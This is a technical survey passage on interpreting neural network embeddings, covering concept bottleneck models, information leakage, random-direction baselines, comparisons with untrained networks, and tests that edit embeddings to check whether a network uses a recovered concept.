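The classifier is usually linear and sparse, so each class depends on only some of the concepts. Suppose "zebra" has a weight of 2 on "striped", 1 on "hooves" and 0 on everything else. A photograph that scores 0.9 on "striped" and 0.5 on "hooves" gets a "zebra" score of 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.3, of which 1.8 comes from "striped". A person can also edit the classifier, for example by setting a weight to zero. This edit applies to all later predictions, whereas correcting a concept score in an ordinary concept bottleneck model changes only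 one prediction.

### Projections from labelled examples

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) uses TCAV's method to find a direction c for each concept from 50 pairs of images, where one image in each pair shows the concept and the other doesn't. The score of an embedding e on that concept is e·c/‖c‖². The example images don't have to come from the network's training data, so that data doesn't need concept labels.

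The table gives accuracy for objects and birds. For skin lesions, it gives the probability that the model scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

| Task | Original network | Bottleneck | Bottleneck plus residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| Everyday objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| Birds | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
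| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The bottleneck lost little performance on birds, which had 112 relevant attributes, but a lot on CIFAR-100, probably because a general list of 170 concepts left out details that distinguish similar classes. Eight medical concepts were nearly enough to match the original network on the first collection of skin lesions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the bottleneck also matched the original network on the second collection, but it scored 0.085 lower.

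The residual is a second linear classifier that predicts from the whole embedding. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained it after fixing the bottleneck, so that it would supply only what the concepts had missed. It recovered most of the lost accuracy, but its contribution can't be explained in terms of the concepts. They found that it mainly changed wrong predictions, and they caution that it may dominate the predictions when the concepts are insufficient.

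### Projections from a vision-language model

If the frozen network is CLIP's image encoder, the example images are unnecessary, because CLIP places images and text in the same space. Its embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as the direction for stripes. With 527 concepts chosen this way, the bottleneck's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 52% to 60%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues expect this method to work less well for specialised concepts, such as the blue-whitish veil that dermatologists look for in melanoma.

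Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*, extended the idea to networks other than CLIP:

1. The language model GPT-3 lists important features of each class, things often seen near it, and broader categories it belongs to.
2. Filters remove long phrases, near-duplicates, concepts too similar to a class name, and concepts that CLIP hardly finds in the training images.
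3. CLIP scores how well each training image fits each remaining concept.
4. Training adjusts one direction per concept in the frozen network's embedding space until the scores on it rise and fall with CLIP's. The comparison standardises both sets of scores and cubes them, so a score of 3 counts as 27 and the clearest examples matter most.
5. The method drops concepts that it could not match well, then trains a sparse classifier with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

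On ImageNet, this bottleneck was 72.0% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the original network. Sparsity accounts for part of the gap, since a sparse classifier trained directly on the unnamed activations reached 74.4%. On CIFAR-100, the bottleneck reached 65.1%, compared with 58.3% for the sparse classifier.

### Projections from unsupervised discovery

A list of concepts written in advance may include some that the network has no direction for. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur et al., 2024) instead uses NMF to extract directions from the embeddings. Its method, UCBM, measures how closely an embedding lines up with each direction, subtracts a threshold learned separately for each concept, and replaces negative results with zero. If the threshold is 0.3, a score of 0.25 becomes 0 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

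UCBM used an average of only 21 of its 3,000 concepts for each ImageNet image, while a label-free bottleneck used 4,238 of 4,521. People can realistically read a list of 21 concepts, but someone has to name them first. Schrodi and colleagues named concepts by hand for only ten classes because of the work involved. In one of their examples, a concept that contributed to the prediction "stingray" is labeled with a question mark instead of a name.

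Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Discover-then-Name* (2024), automated the naming of concepts. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's embeddings of a large, varied image collection. From a list of 20,000 common English words, they then gave each feature the word whose CLIP embedding was closest to it in direction. The names depend heavily on the list. Two features were both named "bridges" until the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge". When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with prominent bridges. In a user study, people found features that closely matched a word much more coherent than those that matched poorly.

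In one test, the training photographs always showed land birds on land and waterbirds on water, so a classifier could rely on the background. Keeping only the bird-related concepts raised accuracy on photographs without this correlation from 82.8% to 89.4%, while removing those concepts instead lowered it to 60.8%. These results are good evidence that people could tell bird concepts from background concepts, but they don't show that every concept was named correctly.

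Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, also start with a sparse autoencoder on CLIP embeddings. In their method, PCBM-ReD, a vision-language model describes the top images for each feature, and a language model turns the descriptions into candidate concepts and scores them. The method discards candidates that are not visible, don't help to distinguish classes, or describe only the background. It then selects concepts one at a time, each time adding the one whose text embedding most improves the reconstruction of the image embeddings. To classify an image, the method rebuilds its embedding from a few of these text embeddings and discards the rest of the image embedding.

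The next table compares each of four of these methods with a classifier that uses the same frozen network without a bottleneck. The networks differ between rows, so only the gap within each row is informative. The bird result for Discover-then-Name comes from Gong and colleagues.

| Method | ImageNet, no bottleneck | ImageNet, bottleneck | Birds, no bottleneck | Birds, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
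| Label-free | 76.1% | 72.0% | 76.7% | 74.3% |
| UCBM | 80.9% | 79.0% | 76.7% | 74.6% |
| Discover-then-Name | 73.3% | 72.9% | 72.1% | 68.4% |
| PCBM-ReD | 83.9% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.8% |

Across 11 image datasets, PCBM-ReD averaged 87.0%, 0.4 points below the classifier without a bottleneck. In a study by Gong and colleagues, 39 volunteers rated its explanations higher than those built from concepts a language model had listed without seeing the images.

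### Leakage

High accuracy shows only that the concept scores contain enough information to predict the answer. It doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful, because shuffling the names among the concepts would change neither the predictions nor the accuracy.

A classifier built on predicted concepts can use information that doesn't come from the concepts themselves. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. The correct value of both concepts was always "no", so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

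Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03 that an image shows a 4 both mean "not a 4", but a classifier can use the difference if odd digits tend to get the higher value. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the score for "4" roughly followed the first principal component of the images, which was enough by itself to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy. This is an example of leakage, where scores carry information about the answer beyond the concepts they are named after.

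Thresholding the scores would remove these small differences, but leakage can remain when there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by dividing pixel space with random hyperplanes. Each concept recorded only which side of one hyperplane an image was on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time among 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from predicted probabilities |
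|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Many random cuts together record roughly where an image lies, though each one alone reveals little. Accuracy with the yes-or-no values stopped improving at about 78%, perhaps because the cuts were too similar. The cuts' coefficients were all positive, so every cut partly measured how much ink the digit contained.

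Using yes-or-no values is still a sensible precaution and may reduce accuracy only slightly. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared the two versions in bottlenecks trained with concept labels. The yes-or-no version was 0.3 percentage points less accurate on birds and 1.3 points less accurate on CIFAR-100.

Leakage can also be measured if true concept labels are available. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training one classifier on the true concept labels and another on the predicted concept scores. If the second classifier predicts the answer better, the scores must contain information that the concepts don't.

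Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a model needs some leakage to be accurate when its list of concepts is incomplete, as real lists usually are. For example, a bottleneck without leakage can't reliably recognise reptiles if "scales" is missing from its list. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that leakage need not stop people from correcting concepts if training also penalises wrong answers when all the concepts have their true values. By this account, a residual classifier is another form of leakage.

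This argument is reasonable for a model that has to predict well and that users can correct. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know which concepts a network has learned, because the leaked information doesn't correspond to any named concept.

### Why random directions work

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain how meaningless directions can preserve all the information a classifier needs. The photographs in the NMF example had a "striped" part (1, 0, 1) and an "animal" part (0, 1, 1). Suppose someone picks the arbitrary directions (1, 2, 0) and (3, 0, −1) for these photographs and names them "furry" and "red".

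| Photograph | Embedding | "Furry" score | "Red" score | 0.2 × "furry" + 0.4 × "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing | (2, 0, 2) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Brown horse | (0, 2, 2) | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Zebra | (2, 2, 4) | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The last column equals the amount of the "striped" part in each photograph. A linear classifier with these weights would detect stripes perfectly, but its explanation would include only fur and redness. Two directions are enough because the embeddings, which have three entries, all lie in a plane.

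The same argument works in higher dimensions. If the embeddings lie in an m-dimensional linear subspace, each one equals Uz, where the columns of U are m basis directions and z contains the coordinates. A matrix P whose K rows are random directions gives the scores PUz. If K is at least m, the columns of PU are linearly independent with probability 1, so the scores determine z exactly. A linear classifier on the scores can then reproduce the original network's final layer.

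Real embeddings probably lie on a curved surface. A version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for such surfaces shows that projecting embeddings onto enough random directions, then rescaling, leaves the distances between them almost unchanged. The number of directions required grows in proportion to the surface's intrinsic dimension, but only with the logarithm of the number of entries in an embedding. It also depends on how curved the surface is and how much distortion is acceptable. Recovering embeddings from a curved surface may require a nonlinear classifier, so the lemma does not guarantee that a sparse linear one will succeed.

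In practice, linear classifiers succeeded even with random directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues froze a set of random directions and trained only the sparse classifier that used them. As they added directions, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with real concepts did only marginally better than those with the same number of random directions. Tests on CIFAR-10, bird images and artificial images gave similar results.

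Many published bottlenecks are large enough for this to matter. The label-free bottleneck for ImageNet had 4,505 concepts, more than twice the 2,048 entries in the embeddings it used. PCBM-ReD has far fewer concepts, but it selects them for how well they reconstruct the embeddings, so its accuracy should stay close to the original model's even if the concepts are named wrongly.

### Testing against known concepts

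To test whether the concepts themselves were correct, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a dataset of artificial images in which each object, such as a red striped square, has a known shape, colour and texture. The frozen network had been trained on images of several objects, while the bottlenecks had to classify images of a single object.

The researchers tested each bottleneck with two classifiers. One was trained on the bottleneck's scores, as usual. The other was a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. Unlike the fixed rule, a trained classifier can compensate for wrong concepts. Guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

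| Source of the concept labels | Concepts predicted correctly | Accuracy, trained classifier | Accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all have the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
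| Task images, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy didn't show which bottlenecks had the wrong concepts. With the fixed rule, accuracy fell to 21% for the bottleneck trained on abstract patterns and to 4% for the one trained on labels from Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects described in words.

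The share of correctly predicted concepts can also mislead, just as overall accuracy does when a concept is usually absent. The Grounding DINO bottleneck probably got 85% of the concepts right by predicting that nearly all of them were absent, which would leave it unable to identify the objects. In the second row, the directions were almost identical to the correct ones, so a badly placed threshold probably explains the 70%.

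Schmalwasser and colleagues call a projection "faithful" if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on the images of the task. The word more often describes how well an explanation matches what a network computes, which this experiment did not test. Leakage is a separate problem. In the first row, every concept was right, but a leakage measure showed that the trained classifier still used extra information in the scores.

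### Why the concepts went wrong

The abstract patterns had correct labels but looked unlike the images in the task. A direction that separates striped from plain patterns may depend on features that single objects don't have. This risk arises whenever concept examples come from another collection, as they did in most of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiments.

The vision-language labels came from the right images but contained systematic errors. If a program labels every picture of water "boat", a projection trained on those labels will learn to detect water. Random errors do less damage. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the average label is 0.75 for images with a boat and 0.25 for images without one, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates them.

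Schmalwasser and colleagues give a condition under which errors in the concept labels do not change which projection is best. The condition is that, for every concept and neuron, the label's error (the assigned label minus the true one) multiplied by the neuron's activation averages to zero over the images. They therefore suggest measuring both the size of the errors and their correlation with the activations.

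The correlation between a program's errors and the activations is, on its own, a poor guide to how useful its labels are. It averaged 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. These figures would suggest that Grounding DINO is the best source of labels, but its bottleneck did worst under the fixed rule. The test was also difficult for these programs, since the images showed geometric shapes on a white background and Grounding DINO had learned from natural photographs. On bird photographs, the errors of all three programs were also correlated with the activations.

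### Checks for a builder

The easiest check is to replace the concept directions with the same number of random ones and retrain the classifier with the same sparsity penalty, repeating this for several random sets. If the named concepts do no better than the random directions, their accuracy is not evidence that they are meaningful. If they do better, the directions are useful for the task, but the names may still be wrong.

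The builder can test whether the concepts match their names by classifying images with a fixed rule. The builder lists the concepts each class should have, without looking at the bottleneck's scores, and assigns each image to the class that best matches its predicted concepts. For birds, the list could come from a field guide. If the trained classifier is much more accurate than this rule, that suggests it is compensating for wrong concepts, though an incomplete list can also cause a gap. Many tasks have no such rule. For these, the builder can label the concepts in a sample of task images by hand and calculate precision and recall for each concept, which would expose a bottleneck that nearly always predicts that a concept is absent.

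If the concept examples come from another collection, the builder should also measure how different that collection is. Schmalwasser and colleagues train a linear classifier to tell from an embedding which collection an image belongs to. If its error rate on new images is ε, the estimated difference is 2(1 − 2ε). This ranges from 0, when the classifier does no better than guessing, to 2, when it is never wrong. An error rate of 10% gives 1.6.

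On the artificial images, this estimate correlated above 0.9 with the change in the concepts' error rate between the two collections. In a comparison of bird photographs with a general collection of labelled images, the correlation was above 0.85. The estimate needs no concept labels for the task images, but it can't detect wrong labels. The Grounding DINO labels were for images from the task itself, so the estimate would have shown no shift.

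## What recovery shows about what the network learned

If a thresholded component recovers "striped", the claim that the network has learned about stripes could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The inputs contain the distinction | People, or a program that sees only the inputs, can tell the groups apart |
| The embedding carries it | A threshold or a probe separates new inputs by their embeddings |
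| Training put it there | The same analysis works clearly less well on an untrained network |
| The network uses it | Changing the embedding along the component changes the output in the expected way |

An embedding depends only on the input, so any distinction that an analyst can read from new embeddings must also exist in the inputs. The inputs may contain distinctions that the embeddings lack, because a network can discard information that its task doesn't require. Later layers may ignore a distinction that training added to the embeddings, and they may use one that even early layers with random weights would have passed on.

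### Finding sentiment in an embedding

Researchers have tested all four claims for sentiment, though not all in the same model. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used a template to write short film reviews in which the adjective and verb were both positive or both negative. They collected GPT-2 Small's embeddings of the adjectives and took the first principal component. It had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the direction of a probe trained on the labels, so PCA found nearly the same direction without using the labels.

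To test the component on other text, they scored tokens from ordinary web pages and kept the top and bottom 0.1%. GPT-4 then judged the sentiment of each token in context. The component agreed with GPT-4 on 81% of the tokens, and the probe agreed on 89%.

GPT-4 saw only the text, so its judgements show that the inputs contain the distinction, and the agreement shows that the embedding also encodes it, at least at the extremes. However, the distinction was easy to find with PCA because the template left little else to vary. On unselected web text, the first component might have represented something quite different.

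### What an untrained network already provides

A network with random weights still produces embeddings that carry information about the input. Suppose an untrained network turns the word "great" into (1, 2) and "awful" into (2, −1). The numbers are arbitrary, but each word always gets the same ones. The direction (−0.2, 0.6) scores "great" at 1 and "awful" at −1, so a probe could use it to sort reviews by sentiment even though the network was never trained.

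To find out what training added, an analyst can make several copies of the network with random weights and repeat the whole analysis on them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a significance test. If b of B random copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a test at the 0.05 level doesn't need many copies.

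The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper's own example is a BERT language model with random weights. Some of its principal components correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at the 5% level. The correlations were weak, and correcting for the number of tests should remove them.

On 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights, though the gap between the trained model and the copies grew in the later layers.

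The test may have missed something BERT learned about sentiment, because it averaged the embeddings of all the words in a sentence, which favours simple word counts. Learning should be easier to see where context matters. In "don't doubt it", "doubt" starts with a negative score but should end with a positive one. Tigges and colleagues found that the PCA score of the negated word flipped between GPT-2's first and tenth layers in 78% of 27 such examples. There is no reason to expect a random network to reverse the scores of negated words in particular, so this points to training, although the same test on copies with random weights would be stronger evidence.

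How much training improves concept recovery varies widely. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on a trained molecule-design network and 0.581 on an untrained one. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a much clearer difference for features built from a few raw activations in language models. Of 175 concepts, none reached the detection threshold in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in an untrained Mistral 7B. A search without labels found only one feature in the three untrained models, and its tokens had nothing recognisable in common.

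The answer also depends on which weights the analyst randomises. In a test on place names, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept the trained word vectors of Pythia-160M and randomised only the layers above them. A probe for latitude and longitude explained about 45% of their variation from the word vectors alone and about 38% from the output of the last random layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the word vectors. Comparing the trained network with this control shows what training the layers added. To measure the effect of all the training, the analyst would have to randomise the word vectors too.

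### Random transformers and automated scores

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared Pythia language models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with three random versions of each. The first was the model before training. For the second, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained word vectors.

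They trained autoencoders on every version and sampled 100 features from each. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from its top examples, then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in new text had activated the feature.

The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also replaced each word's vector in the trained model with fresh noise every time the word appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. This suggests that much of the score comes from the fixed link between a word and its vector, which random weights preserve.

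The features themselves differed between the random and trained models. In the random models, they tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers", at every depth. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and one responded to tokens related to economic development and growth. Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores don't measure how abstract a feature is. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing the network learned in training.

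The warning also applies to PCA and NMF, since a component can be easy to name because of structure already in the inputs. But the overlap in scores may not occur with these methods. The autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the embedding had entries, enough for many individual words to have their own feature. Fifty principal components are too few for that, so they have to describe differences shared by many inputs.

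When using NMF on image networks, the main risk is probably mistaking colour and texture for learned concepts, since random filters can also pick them up. A part that responds to green areas is therefore weaker evidence of learning than one that responds to dogs' heads. In either case, the analyst should run PCA or NMF on an untrained copy of the network rather than rely on the autoencoder result.

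### Comparing kinds of training

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows whether training matters, but not which kind of training produced a concept. *Fast Concept Mapping* (Clay, König and colleagues, 2021) was an early comparison of different kinds of training, using images from a simulated maze. Its three networks had the same layers up to an embedding of 256 neurons. One controlled an agent that earned rewards for reaching situations it could not predict. Another was an autoencoder, and the third was a classifier trained on labels for the objects present in the images.

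Fast Concept Mapping reads a concept from an embedding as follows:

1. Take five images that show the concept, such as a door to the next level.
2. In each image, list every pair of neurons that are both more active than their own averages.
3. Keep the ten pairs that occur in the most images, and give them weights that reflect how often they occurred and add up to 1.
4. In a new image, add up the weights of the pairs that are active. If the total passes a threshold, usually 20%, count the concept as present.

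The method worked about as well on the agent's embeddings as on the classifier's, and better than on the autoencoder's for all six concepts. For the agent, it worked worst on keys and the doors they open, which the agent hadn't yet learned to handle. This suggests that a network can learn recognisable categories without labels if those categories matter to its task.

The comparison with the autoencoder is less secure. Only about 8 of the agent's 256 neurons were active for a typical image, which suits a method that looks for pairs of active neurons. The autoencoder's embeddings were much denser, so another method might have found more in them. The random baseline also used binary vectors unrelated to the images, and an untrained network would have been harder to beat.

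### Changing the embedding

To test whether a network uses a component, an analyst edits the embedding and lets the remaining layers continue from there. If w is the component's direction, with length 1, there are three common edits:

- **Removal** replaces the embedding e with e − (w·e)w, which sets the score to zero.
- **Addition**, or steering, replaces e with e + aw, where a sets the strength of the change.
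- **Reconstruction** replaces e with a version rebuilt from all the components, which tests whether they are sufficient together.

Edits can produce embeddings that the network would never compute. The zebra in the first example had the embedding (2, 0, 1) and a score of 2 on (0.6, 0, 0.8). Removing the component gives (0.8, 0, −0.6), but a layer that replaces negative values with zero can't produce −0.6. A wrong answer might then be due to the strange embedding rather than the loss of stripes. Patching is a milder edit that replaces the score with that of another input. With the brown horse's score of 1, the zebra's embedding becomes (1.4, 0, 0.2).

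Tigges and colleagues patched sentiment scores between positive and negative texts in the language model Pythia-1.4B. The table shows how often the patching reversed the model's preference between a positive and a negative word.

| Direction | Template reviews | Real review phrases |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Direction trained to reverse the preference | 100% | 53.5% |
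| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

The model clearly uses something along the PCA component, since a random direction had almost no effect, but the component transferred poorly to real reviews. Removing a sentiment direction eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying real reviews. With two equally common classes, an accuracy of 100% would fall to 62%. Nearly half of the loss came from removing the direction at commas, where the model apparently stores a summary of the preceding words.

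Testing a concept's role by removing it from an embedding requires a control, because any large change can harm a network's performance. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used labelled texts to find directions for eight emotions in two Qwen2.5 models. They then compared removing these directions with random removals that changed the embeddings by the same amount. Probes using only the scores on the emotion directions classified the sentiment of tweets with 89% and 91% accuracy. Yet removing the directions lowered the models' own accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than the random removals did. On film reviews, the extra loss was under 0.7 points and not statistically significant. An embedding can therefore carry far more information about a concept than the network appears to need.

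A removal test can also underestimate how much the network uses what was removed. Suppose two neurons both detect stripes, and the network answers "zebra" if either is active. Removing one neuron doesn't change the answer, even though the network uses both. Activating one for a horse without stripes does change the answer, so it helps to try more than one kind of edit.

### Adding predictions to NMF

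Plain NMF minimizes only the error in reconstructing the embeddings, and a small error can greatly change the network's predictions. If a class's score is 20 times some activation, an error of 0.1 in that activation changes the score by 2 and the odds of the class by a factor of about 7.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, therefore add a penalty for changed predictions. FACE minimises

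½‖A − UV‖² + λ KL(p‖q), where no entry of U or V is negative.

Here p contains the class probabilities that the network computes from the original embeddings, q contains those it computes from the reconstructions, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the sum of p ln(p/q) over the classes. If the network gives two classes 90% and 10% from the original embedding, but 60% and 40% from the reconstruction, KL is about 0.23 even though the top class is the same, because the probability of that class has fallen.

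Bhusal and colleagues started with images that the classifier ResNet-34 identified correctly. The classifier recognised only 40% of the trains after reconstruction with CRAFT, which uses plain NMF, but still identified every image correctly after reconstruction with FACE. For English springer spaniels, it still gave the right answer after reconstruction with CRAFT or ICE, but the probabilities shifted considerably.

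The next table gives averages for ten ImageNet classes and four facial attributes, with 25 parts per class. As before, a higher deletion score means that removing the most important parts harms the classifier more.

| Method | Error, ImageNet | KL, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Error, faces | KL, faces | Deletion, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.365 |
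| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.604 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.635 |

ICE reproduced the embeddings best but did worst on deletion, which confirms that reconstruction error is a poor guide to what the classifier uses. FACE's low KL is less informative because the method minimises KL directly. On ImageNet, its KL was only slightly lower than CRAFT's, so the deletion score is better evidence there. A very large penalty made the ImageNet results worse.

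The parts sometimes changed unexpectedly. For "gray hair", CRAFT's top part covered the hair, while FACE's covered facial features. The classifier may have used signs of age in the face, but Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people can understand FACE's parts. Preserving predictions doesn't validate the individual parts either, since random projections can also do that.

### One concept, several subspaces

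More than one direction may carry a concept. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, divide the embedding space into a subspace meant to hold a concept and the rest of the space. They then train probes on both parts, for the concept itself and for another one:

- **Retention** is the accuracy for the concept inside the subspace.
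- **Leakage** is the accuracy for the concept outside it. (This is a different meaning from leakage in concept bottlenecks.)
- **Purity** is the error rate for the other concept inside the subspace, so higher is better.
- **Interference** is the error rate for the other concept outside it, so lower is better.

The earlier two-concept network shows why all four are useful. It embeds an input as c₁(1, 0) + c₂(0.6, 0.8), where c₁ is "striped", c₂ is "animal", and the two are independent. The table compares the direction in which the network embeds stripes, (1, 0), with the best direction for reading them, (0.8, −0.6) when scaled to length 1.

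| Measure for "striped" | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | 100% | 100% |
| Leakage | 50% | 75% |
| Purity | 25% | 50% |
| Interference | 0% | 0% |

Both directions detect stripes perfectly. Removing the reading direction leaves enough information to detect them with 75% accuracy, but removing (1, 0) leaves none, so accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

Naowarat and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT's embeddings of short biographies. Logistic regression and LEACE, a method designed to erase concepts, each found a subspace that retained all the readable information about gender. Much of that information also remained outside the regression's subspace, but almost none remained outside LEACE's. Removing the gender subspace did not reduce the information about people's professions. But removing LEACE's subspace for 28 professions made gender harder to predict,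 so testing in only one direction can miss an overlap between two concepts.

LEACE was less reliable on new data. Naowarat and colleagues fitted a subspace in HuBERT, a speech model, to 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others. The subspace missed much of the information about the new voices. Enlarging it captured more of that information, but also captured information about speech sounds. The study covers only methods that use labels, but an analyst with labelled inputs could calculate the same four measures for a PCA or ICA component.

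### When a successful edit misleads

Edits are hardest to interpret when concepts usually occur together. In the two-concept network, suppose "striped" and "animal" are each present in half the inputs, are both present or both absent in 90% of inputs, and the later layers respond only to "animal". PCA's leading component is still (2, 1), with scores of 0.89(c₁ + c₂). A threshold of 1 picks out 90% of the striped inputs and no unstriped ones, so "striped" seems a good name for the component.

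The later layers detect animals with the vector (0, 1.25), whose dot product with the embedding is c₂. Removing the component changes this dot product to 0.5(c₂ − c₁), which is zero in the 90% of inputs where the two concepts agree, so the network can no longer detect animals in those inputs. The analyst might conclude that the network relies on stripes to detect animals, although it never uses them.

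A comparison with random directions wouldn't necessarily expose this mistake, because removing a random direction in a large space would usually do less damage. Testing the unedited network on inputs that separate the concepts would expose it, since the network responds the same way to plain and striped horses and ignores zebra crossings. Khan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their study, where the effects of removing emotion directions may come from sentiment information that those directions share with others.

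Successful edits also don't prove that a method has found directions the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on real language models but kept some parts at or near random values. These versions scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, compared with 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders. An autoencoder with tens of thousands of directions probably has some that work for an edit, whether or not it learned them.

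### The network's concepts or the analyst's

The argument that recovered concepts are the network's own is based largely on similar results across methods and languages. PCA, which uses no labels, found nearly the same sentiment direction as a probe, and ICA found similar axes in seven languages.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, define a concept as a group of input parts that has an effect only when all of them are present, such as the words "green hand" when they mean a beginner. If v is the network's output score, the effect of the pair is v(both) − v(only "green") − v(only "hand") + v(neither). In their experiments on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes, only about 20 to 80 groups had a considerable effect on a given input. Many of the same groups recurred across inputs and in separately trained networks. This supports the idea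 that networks learn reusable concepts, but it doesn't show that PCA or NMF finds them, because these groups are not directions in an embedding.

The opposing argument is that the analyst's data and method produce the categories. PCA returns components for any table, and k-means always returns clusters. The film-review template made sentiment the main difference between inputs, so it is unsurprising that several methods found it. Agreement between networks may come from their shared training data. Squires and Ravikumar showed that recovering a unique set of concepts requires assumptions about how concepts produce embeddings. Analysts can rarely check these assumptions in a real network.

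One reply is that the choice of data can make a direction easy to find but can't make it work on other data. The sentiment component also sorted tokens from ordinary web pages, which weren't used to find it. Reflecting the training data doesn't count against a concept either, because learning is largely picking up structure from data. Researchers can test whether the network learned that structure by comparing it with an untrained network.

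*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* responds that several incompatible explanations may still fit all the evidence. Someone who believes that a network implements one particular algorithm needs evidence that rules out the others. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always decide between them. For the two identical stripe detectors, "the network uses the first" and "the network uses the second" are equally simple. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, and judging each by how well it helps predict and control the network for a stated purpose.

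The network itself seems to distinguish positive from negative sentiment, because patching the sentiment direction changes the output on text that wasn't used to find that direction. It is less clear that the exact PCA component reflects the network, since it worked far less well on real reviews than on the template. This suggests that the component's direction depends a good deal on the template.
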